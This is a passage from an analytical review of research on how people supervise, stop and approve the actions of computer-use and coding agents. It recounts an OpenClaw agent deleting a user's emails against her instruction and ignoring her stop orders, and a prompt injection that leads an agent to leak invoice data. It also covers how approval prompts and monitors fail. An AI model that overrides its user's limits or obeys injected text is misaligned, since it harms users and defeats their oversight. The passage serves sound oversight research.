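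The researchers then recruited 22 people, who did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised an agent on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, the most careful of the six, and participants watched recordings of its work. They could pause the video or skip the rest of the task to signal disagreement, and letting the video run counted as approval.

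Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to be tricked in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were supervising, but their own percentages show an improvement in only ten. People did worse when supervising in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the trick in both conditions. Averaged over all 16 tasks, supervising raised the avoidance rate from 72% to 85%.

Much of that improvement may belong to the agent. When Operator worked alone, it avoided the trick in 11 of the tasks and stopped to ask the user in the remaining five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a supervisor could have got those 11 right by doing nothing. The other five say more about what the person contributed:

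| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People still did better as supervisors on four of these five tricks. But on average they avoided only 54% of the tricks, even though the agent had handed them the decision in these cases. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result changes a figure by around nine percentage points. The apparent harm in the last row reflects the results of just one or two people.

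Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from tricks they hadn't identified, but it also left the task unfinished, which the avoidance rate doesn't reflect. Someone supervising an agent at work couldn't abandon a task at every surprise. When nothing surprised them, most participants accepted the agent's actions without further thought, though they nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation.

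Watching the agent narrowed what participants noticed. The screen showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and the browser in another. Eight participants described switching between the two and missing actions that went by too quickly. Some gave up on the browser and followed only the text. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention they might have spent on the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said the agent had clicked on an item and "I did not even see other ones".

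Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when they supervised the agent, against 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Supervision went with better outcomes but slightly lower awareness. This makes sense if the agent avoided much of the manipulation for them, but the lower awareness would be dangerous with a less careful agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an independent basis for judgement among the requirements for overseeing an agent while it runs. A supervisor who reads only the agent's text, or looks only where its cursor goes, has very little independent basis for judgement.

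Participants could watch the agent live but could not take over by steering it or clicking on the page themselves, so the experiment does not show how much they would have noticed if they had been free to look around.

### What users want to see and control

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked what people would like instead. The researchers, most of them at Apple, recruited 20 employees of a large technology company and gave them what appeared to be a working agent but was actually a researcher moving the mouse from another room. This let the team stage normal, faulty and risky runs on either a holiday rental site or a shopping site.

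When everything went well, participants wanted to be able to see the agent's actions without having to watch them. One pointed out that following every step in real life would save little time or energy. They preferred a short progress summary that they could expand for more detail, with the agent's reasons shown only where it had made a real choice. Some saw a use for watching besides stopping the agent. One said that seeing it scroll through a list of rentals would reveal that it had looked at only six. Some Magentic-UI users had encountered the same kind of failure.

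Participants disagreed about when a plan was useful. Some always wanted one, to check that the agent had understood them. Others thought a plan was worth reading only if the job was long, unfamiliar or risky, or if they meant to let the agent work unsupervised. Participants also stressed that the agent should tell them when it departed from a plan they had agreed to. Without that notice, a person who approved a plan and left would wrongly believe that the agents were still following it.

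In one kind of faulty run, the agent got stuck in a loop because the requested version of the product was unavailable. In the other, it worked smoothly but selected the wrong option. Many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent had made a mistake or was stuck, and then typed a new instruction. One called the button "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't staring at the screen, and several thought such a user could easily miss an error. They wanted the agent to notify them of problems, though it can do so only for problems it detects.

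Participants wanted to be able to go back as well as stop the agent. They suggested returning to an earlier step without losing the rest of the work, or using a diagram of the agent's choices to send it down a different branch. Magentic-UI's users similarly asked to rerun a task from a corrected step.

The users wanted the agent to ask permission before doing anything irreversible when making purchases or contacting other people. One would let the agent log in and fill in the payment details as long as it stopped before the final click. Another was frightened when the agent was about to start a voice call with a customer representative. How much they would let the agent do alone depended on the stakes, so ordering a pizza needed less supervision than making a large purchase.

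These opinions come from people who work in technology and who were watching closely because a researcher had asked them to. They show which controls users would ask for, but people often ask for controls that they later ignore. Still, one request fits the experimental results well. Several participants wanted the plan to mark risky steps in advance so that they could approve those steps in particular. A user who has seen "pay for the tickets" marked in the plan knows to come back for that step, and an agent that pauses there gets the kind of attention that Tang and colleagues' participants gave to explicit requests. The plan would then help users oversee the execution instead of replacing that oversight. Nobody has yet compared this combination with a plan alone or a live view alone.

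### What it takes to stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, set a limit for her agent in advance. She saw the agent break it and objected within minutes, but the agent continued. Fortune (2026) reported that her post about the incident drew close to 10 million views.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and took instructions through a chat on her phone. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages. Screenshots reproduced by Futurism's *Safety Last* show it proposing to "trash EVERYTHING" older than a certain date except the messages on its list to keep. According to the times given by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she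 wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. She then ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process she could find.

Accounts differ on how much she lost. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wiped the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction and that it wouldn't happen again.

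Neither a better plan nor closer watching would have fixed this. A primer listed by the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides effective oversight into knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Yue knew a great deal about such systems and was reading the messages as they came in, but she lacked control over the system's behaviour.

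Her limit failed first, which Yue attributes to compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working. She says her inbox was large enough to trigger it, and her instruction was lost in the process. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, and even many more tests there could have missed the weakness. In the formula π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), the user's constraint *c* existed only as a sentence in the history *h*, and was lost when the software shortened *h*. A limit that has to hold must be stored outside the history, for example in account settings that let the agent read mail but not delete it.

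Her orders to stop failed for a related reason. They were more text for the model to process, and the system was busy carrying out commands. One of those commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A program that loops this way can go on deleting for some time without any input from the model, and even a model that has processed the word "stop" may not act on it. A stop control therefore has to act on the software that runs the agent. It should end the current command and prevent the next one, regardless of the model's output. *When Agents Act Unwatched* includes this "stopping effect" in its requirements. Closing the processes on the Mac mini had this effect, but the machine was in another room.

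The control also has to work from wherever the person gives the orders. Someone who can start an agent from a phone needs to be able to kill it from the phone, including anything it has set running in the background. A dedicated stop command does not guarantee this. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) for early June lists a fix to the program's command for compacting a conversation. Before the fix, users could not cancel a long compaction, and the "/stop" command did nothing while it ran. There is no sign that this fault played a part in Yue's case, but it shows how a stop command can work in ordinary use and fail in a part of the program that its developers had not connected to it.

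Many users will not be there to respond, so the designer has to decide what happens when nobody answers. CowPilot goes ahead if the user does not object within five seconds. Microsoft takes the opposite approach in a preview feature of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. When the model detects possible hostile instructions on a page, the software emails a human reviewer and stops the run if no reply comes within the time limit. This leaves some work unfinished when the reviewer is away, but it is the safer default for deletions and payments, because the user can restart a task but may not be able to reverse a deletion or payment.

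When several agents are at work, pausing one action is harder than stopping everything. If the orchestrator has one agent comparing ticket prices, another booking a train and a third drafting an email to the family, the user may want to hold the booking while the other work continues. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the software track which actions depend on which, so that it suspends only those that need the output of the held action. The paper warns that if every pause halts the whole system, organisations will oversee less. The scheme works only if the software has the dependencies right. For example, the email can be written before the train is booked, but it will be wrong if the train times change.

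During a takeover, it can be unclear whether the person or the agent is in control. Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted an unmistakable signal, such as a dimmed screen while the agent is working, a cursor in a different colour, and a button to say they had finished. Without one, a person may start typing into a form that the agent is about to submit. Handing control back is also risky, because the agents planned their next actions for the situation before the pause. If the user has since changed the date of the museum visit, a payment that was waiting for approval may now be for the wrong day. For held actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that the system check every dependent action against current conditions before running it.

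## When should the agents stop and ask?

A stop command works only if the user gives it, but designers can also build agents that stop and ask without being told to. One reason to stop is that the next action may be impossible to reverse. An agent that is about to pay for museum tickets should ask first for this reason, even if every earlier step was correct. Another reason is that the risk of an unnoticed error grows with the amount of unchecked work. An agent that has copied forty opening times into a table has done nothing dangerous, but it may have misread the third one and planned the day around it. A rule that stops agents only before payments will miss this error, and a check after every ten steps may come after a payment has been made.

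### Stopping before an action that could do harm

Magentic-UI uses a two-stage rule to decide whether an action needs the user's approval. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Mozannar and colleagues give the examples of uploading a file (always), clicking a button (maybe) and scrolling (never). The software asks the user to allow or refuse every "always" action and runs every "never" action without asking. It sends each "maybe" action, along with the history of the task, to an automated reviewer called the judge, which answers only yes or no to whether the user must approve.

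Under its instructions, the judge must consider whether the action could threaten anyone's safety or security, be hard to undo, harm data or privacy, or affect other people. If any of these applies, or if the judge is unsure, the action goes to the user for approval. In the instructions' examples, clicking a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase needs approval, but typing an ordinary search query does not.

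On the museum errand, the rule would treat four common actions like this:

| Action | What Magentic-UI does | The user can undo it if | The user can't undo it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling through tickets | Runs it | there is nothing to undo | the site treats scrolling as agreement to its terms |
| Adding tickets to a cart | Asks the judge | the tickets just sit in the cart | the same button also places the order |
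| Paying | Asks the judge, whose instructions require approval | the museum gives full refunds | the tickets are non-refundable |
| Sending an email | Asks the judge, whose instructions require approval | the mail program holds messages briefly before sending | somebody has read it |

Three of these actions are clicks, so the developers' marks don't distinguish between them. The marks mainly spare the judge from reviewing harmless scrolling, and the protection for payments and emails depends on the judge. Mozannar and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy.

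Half of the study's twelve users thought the system didn't need to ask before adding an item to a cart. Several wanted it to ask before paying, and two preferred too many prompts to too few. Four wanted a third reply besides "allow" and "refuse". That seems reasonable, since a user who sees a booking for the right museum on the wrong date wants to correct it, and a refusal doesn't tell the agent what to change.

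### Why reversibility depends on context

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. The agent must already have the rights to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted calendar entry may meet all three conditions, but an email fails the last once the recipient opens it, even if the sender can still delete the message.

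A follow-up email can reduce the damage but not remove it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions "compensatable" and proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it cannot reverse. Otherwise, a user who presses "undo" may wrongly believe that nothing happened.

Time also matters, because an action that the user could safely undo at first may become irreversible once other people have changed the same file or database. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of recovering files and databases after an agent had changed them. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could destroy a row that somebody else had entered, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

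Reversibility is difficult to label, even for people who have thought hard about it. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes, ranging from those that only read data to those that nobody can take back, such as disclosures to outsiders. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI model's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. Another 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to reverse. Some of the disagreement came from unsettled questions, such as whether to count the chance that somebody notices a change before the agent reverses it. Neither set of ratings is a reliable answer key, but the mismatch suggests that choosing between "always", "maybe" and "never" may take developers longer than they expect.

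A fixed mark also ignores what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page looks harmless, but if the agent has just read the user's private files, the address it requests can carry their contents to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that takes earlier actions into account and applied it to recordings of agents' work, including 29 runs in which they could identify the action that carried out an attack. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that asks before every change would have stopped it in 18. On 1,209 harmless runs, the two produced almost the same number of prompts, about 1.6 per run. The 11 extra catches all came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so the result is good evidence for that idea but not for the guard as a whole. Magentic-UI's list of permitted websites also protects against some of these leaks.

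Reversibility doesn't measure harm. Sending a thank-you note is irreversible but trivial, while opening a confidential folder to the whole company for an hour may be serious even if the agent then restores the old settings. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as an addition to judgements of severity. Reversibility helps determine when the agent should ask. If the user can actually reverse a mistake, the agent can wait until the work is finished, but otherwise it has to ask beforehand.

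### Stopping because the work may have gone wrong

Most of an agent's steps are harmless individually, so a designer has to decide how many the agent can take between checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this decision as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They began by watching eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result.

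People mostly dealt with errors the same way. They compared the final screen with what they expected (confirm). If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnose). They told the agent how to fix it (correct) and waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo).

The model built on this cycle assigns a time to each of the four parts, and each step has a probability *p* of being right if everything before it was right. After one error, the model counts all later work as wrong until the agent has redone it. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

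T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. T(j) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, and T(m − 1) is the same time measured from the last good step before the error. The user always spends time confirming. If the work is right, the task continues from *j*. If it is wrong, the user also spends time finding, explaining and repeating the faulty part, and the task continues from the step before the error.

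A program can schedule the checks by working backwards from the last step, which always gets one. For each earlier step, it finds the best place for the next check. Checks are closer together where errors are likely, and further apart where confirming takes longer or where finding errors and redoing the work is quick. In one simulated task of 16 steps, the schedule had a check at nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only the final check when each step succeeded 99% of the time.

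### A task with twenty steps

Consider a 20-step task in which each step succeeds 95% of the time. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Suppose that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes 3, and redoing one step takes 10, which are the values Zhou and colleagues used in their image-editing simulations. The equation then gives these expected times in seconds:

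| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Waiting for redone steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 210.5 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 224.2 |
| After every five steps | 50.5 | 8.9 | 31.6 | 91.0 |
| Only at the end | 20.5 | 24.7 | 110.5 | 155.7 |

The totals leave out the agent's first run, which takes 200 seconds under any schedule, and the time spent writing corrections, which is the same on average because the agent makes about one error per task under every schedule.

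Checking every five steps is the fastest of the three options. The exact spacing matters little, since three, four or five evenly spaced checks all take between 91 and 95 seconds.

However, the result depends on counting the wait for redone steps as the user's time. Someone who answers emails while the agent repeats its work loses only the time spent confirming and diagnosing, about 59 seconds with checks every five steps and 45 seconds with a single check at the end. The single check therefore takes less of that user's time, although the task takes longer to finish.

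The case against checking every step is also weaker than it looks in the table. The calculation uses 10 seconds for confirming a step but only 3 for inspecting one during diagnosis. If confirming a step also took 3 seconds, checking all twenty would take about 77 seconds, less than either of the other two schedules. Step-by-step checks may therefore suit someone who is already watching the screen. Even 10 seconds is probably too low an estimate for someone the agent has to call back from other work.

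### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university. They supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants supervised each task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent ran at a fixed speed and made errors copied from real agents' failures.

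Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most also disagreed that the intermediate checks interrupted their flow.

The time saving came almost entirely from catching early errors. When the agent went wrong near the start, intermediate checks cut the time by about 29%, because they kept the agent from building a long stretch of work on the mistake. The checks cut the time by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

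The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Each comparison used two runs with an error in the same place. If agents were 87.5% to 93% accurate per step, as the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and extra checks on those runs would only add time. More reliable agents would produce even more error-free runs. The participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, which took up 78% of the total time.

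The experiment compared the schedule only with checking at the end. In separate simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared it with checks at random steps, and the schedule did only slightly better than the best random policy, which used the same number of checks. Most of the benefit seems to come from having roughly the right number of checks, so a developer who can't estimate the reliability of every step could still get much of it.

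### Will a person who checks see the error?

The model assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is right, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a questionable hotel, for example one that cost slightly more but had better transport, and it was unclear whether this was a mistake. In the other three, participants saw that the game had gone wrong but did not find the first bad step, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

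The most common kind of agent error in that study was a mismatch between the list of actions and what had happened on the screen, which is easy to miss. In one case the list recorded a click on July 4th, while the screenshot showed July 9th. A user who checks only the list will approve the wrong date. For the main experiment, the researchers report times and preferences but not how many errors people missed.

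More frequent checks can save time without catching more errors. Suppose that a user notices an error 80% of the time and never rechecks approved work. In the 20-step task, about 19% of finished runs would then contain an undetected error, whether the user checks after every step, every five steps or only at the end. This is because the agent makes the same number of errors on average under each schedule, and the user has one chance to catch each error.

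Intermediate checks would catch more errors if a later check gave the user a second chance to notice an earlier mistake, or if people inspected a short series of steps more carefully than a long one. In the experiment, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks. The researchers attribute this to people having fewer steps to consider, but people may also have checked less carefully. How well people judge what an agent shows them therefore matters at least as much as the spacing of the checks.

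The schedule also has to account for dangerous actions, because the model includes only time. If the agent pays for the tickets at step 13, a user who checks every five steps won't look until step 15, after the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. These need not increase the number of interruptions. With checks after steps 6, 12 and 20, the expected time in the example is about 93 seconds, only two more than with checks every five steps, and the second check comes just before the payment. That prompt should show the date and number of visitors as well as the price, since the user is both approving the payment and checking the agent's earlier work.

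### Asking what the user wants

Sometimes the agent lacks information it needs, such as how far the family is willing to travel. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent estimate how much an answer would improve its expected performance, subtract a penalty for asking, and ask only if the difference is positive. A question about travel is useless if every museum on the list is within walking distance, but it may be more useful than any other question if the choice is between a museum nearby and one two hours away.

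Agents that reason about the value of their questions can ask fewer of them without making the results worse. In a household-planning task in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), such an agent satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than one trained to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions.

How much an answer helps also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a missing detail and supplied it at different points in the work. Each agent had three attempts and was counted as successful if at least one worked. On a set of short tasks with software tools, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40% of the time. The success rate was 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50% when they learned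 it 30% of the way through. By 70%, the answer no longer helped. Missing details about which data to use mattered less at first, but supplying them still helped a little until about halfway through.

These figures come from a few dozen combinations of task and model, and the pattern was much weaker elsewhere. In Gulati and colleagues' coding results, agents did better with an answer than without one even when it came 90% of the way through, which contradicts their claim that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. Asking about the goal early is still sound advice, because a wrong goal can spoil everything that follows.

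The models in the study did not ask early on their own. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The leading models have changed since then, but developers can't assume a model will choose a good moment to ask unless someone has tested it.

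An agent can keep working after it asks a question. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that can search for a missing fact, ask the user, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In one of their examples, a search has a 50% chance of finding the fact, and the user is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the user has to answer in 50% of cases. An agent with other useful work should ask at once. If the user is available, it should do that work while it waits for the answer. If the user is away, it should search and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. The user then answers in 75% of cases, but the overall result is better because the answer arrives while the agent is doing something useful. On the museum errand, the agent could ask which day suits the family and compare prices in the meantime.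 Wang and colleagues conclude that asking few questions is not in itself a sign of good design.

### One question at a time, or several together?

Two of Magentic-UI's users wanted the agent to put several questions into one interruption instead of spreading them out. The drawback is that a message with three questions is harder to read and answer. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, include both considerations in a measure of what questions cost the user. For each message that asks something, the cost is:

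1 + reading effort + avoidability

Reading effort and avoidability each run from 0 to 1. A message scores worse on reading effort if it bundles several requests, and worse on avoidability if the user has already given the answer, the agent could look it up, or the task doesn't need it.

This measure favours combining questions that are worth asking. Two separate questions count as at least 2 units of effort, even if both are clear and necessary. One message containing both counts as at most 2, however hard it is to read, if its avoidability is 0. The researchers chose the equal weights, but human judgments give the measure some support. When judges compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more.

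Combining questions still has a drawback that the formula leaves out, because the agent may have to hold the first question until it has thought of the others. The delay matters little before the work begins, when the agent can ask about the day, the distance and the budget together, but it matters more later, especially if the delayed question is about the goal. Some questions also depend on earlier answers. For example, the agent needs to know whether the family wants to go in the morning or the afternoon before it asks which afternoon slot they prefer.

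Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask can make it choose better ones. Zhang and colleagues allowed eight models between one and three questions per task in simulated customer service and online shopping. Compared with unlimited questions, this reduced the burden on the user by 36–73% and preserved 86–94% of the task score. The limit did not count logins or confirmations that the company's rules required. Designers of computer-use agents should make the same exemption, so that an agent that has used its three questions on seating preferences can still ask before it pays.

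How many questions an agent should ask depends on whose time it is using. *LHAW* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.9% of the checkpoints when told it could ask a supervisor and 56% when told it could ask an executive, but it gained more from each question to the executive. Which result is better depends on the user, since some would happily answer more questions to get a more complete job.

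### Nobody knows which interruptions were worthwhile

Magentic-UI's designers had no set of correct answers for when to interrupt. To build one, they would have needed to know what the agent would have done without each interruption. Gulati and colleagues had the information missing from each task, so they could find this out by running the task with and without it. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate each question before the answer arrived. Both methods rely on artificial tasks with a known right answer, and neither can be repeated on a real user's purchase, which happens only once.

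The user's reply is a poor measure of whether the agent needed to ask. If the user corrects a detail, such as a date, the question was probably useful. If the user approves, the agent may have interrupted for nothing, or the user may have missed a mistake. A system that learned to ask less whenever users approved would treat both cases as unnecessary interruptions. It would also stop asking about payments that users nearly always approve, even though each approval gave the agent permission it did not otherwise have.

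## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Usage figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that people approve many actions without reading the prompts closely. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

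Many users had also reduced how often the agent asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python. The second permission is almost as broad as the first, because a short Python program can also delete a folder. At some point, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

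Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". People's choice to switch prompts off is stronger evidence for this than the approval rate, since someone who does so is clearly tired of them.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether developers catch dangerous commands, because the rate depends heavily on what the agent proposes. If three in every 100 commands deserve a refusal, a developer with perfect judgement would approve 97%, but so would one who refused three at random and let nearly all the bad ones through. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves 97% is refusing about 30 commands to stop at most one. Anthropic's earlier article reported a rate of 93%, and the rise to 97% could mean that users became less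 careful or that the agent proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness, because people can reject a plan when they prefer a different approach but have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, the 39% figure shows that users read some of what the agent presents to them and are willing to object.

Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for going online or using connected tools. The overall share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code (61%)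 and the rest (67%). Reviewing the finished code may not reveal that the agent read a password file while producing it.

Developers who knew about the danger did not report approving actions more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they heard and how they approved actions. The figures are developers' own estimates of their habits, and the sample kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening for bots and careless answers.

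Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts out of fatigue and skipping the review when a deadline was close.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer.

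The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer alone caught 800 and the person alone caught 6, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

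If a person and the model reviewer had both checked each command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer would have stopped alone. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, but would have refused about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The most likely reason for the difference is that some commands looked ordinary to both people and the model.

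People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although part of it may arise because people who click quickly answer more prompts and so make up more of the later responses. Fatigue can't explain why people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so asking rarely enough to prevent fatigue would still have left a poor catch rate in this experiment.

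### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic designed both the product and the comparison, and it published these results to justify making its automated reviewer the default. The article does not list the commands or report how often the testers refused harmless ones. False refusals matter for judging both the testers and the automated reviewer, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The automated reviewer did not block everything in ordinary use (it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier internal tests), but the experiment compares only how often dangerous commands were caught.

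The artificial workspace probably lowered the human score because the paid testers, unlike developers on their own machines, had none of their own work at risk when a command would wipe a folder. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing there was worth protecting. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The net effect is hard to estimate, but it would have to be very large to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

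It is also unclear how well the result carries over from coding to browsing. A shell command can be hard even for a programmer to read, while a prompt to pay €90 for museum tickets requires no technical knowledge. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study nearly always examined an action when their browsing agent asked for confirmation, though they still fell for many of the tricks. People probably consider a browsing agent's requests more carefully than the 13.6% figure suggests, at least for payments.

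Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, and his doubts are mostly about Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. He also points out that the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. That advice relies on people being more attentive than the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, and the obvious way to make them so is to give them fewer prompts and more information to judge each one.

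### When every step is allowed but the result is not

Most approval prompts give people very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews the designs in use and finds that most prompts in real products are a single line showing a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on users' files and counts 31 in which the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing software, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains.

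Showing the contents of the file would fix that case, but not one in which the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in one vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

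The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks normal, so even someone who reads the whole approval prompt carefully has no reason to refuse. But sending the attachment would violate an instruction the user gave at the start, because of the rows used to create it. Waghmare and Sufi's guard handled a similar problem by treating a web visit as a possible leak after the agent had read private files.

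To make the connection visible, the software has to keep track of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues record every operation the agent carries out, without relying on the agent's own description. When the agent writes a file *z′* after reading inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits the origins *L* of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This rule can be overly cautious, because the agent may have read a file without using it. The record also has to show whether the agent added up the invoice rows or copied them, since a file that contains only totals still comes from the raw invoices. If part of the record is missing, the system returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

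### Four prompts for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether such a record helps people decide. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the recipient and the attachment. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the "ledger", contained the same facts as the log, but a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. It did not show whether this broke the rule.

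Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests, which gave 960 decisions in all.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

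Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. With the ledger, people made 10 fewer unsafe approvals out of 120 than with the log. After adjusting for the task, the length of the job and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). Organising the facts well may therefore help a lot or not at all. The ledger also saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, which is some reason to prefer it anyway.

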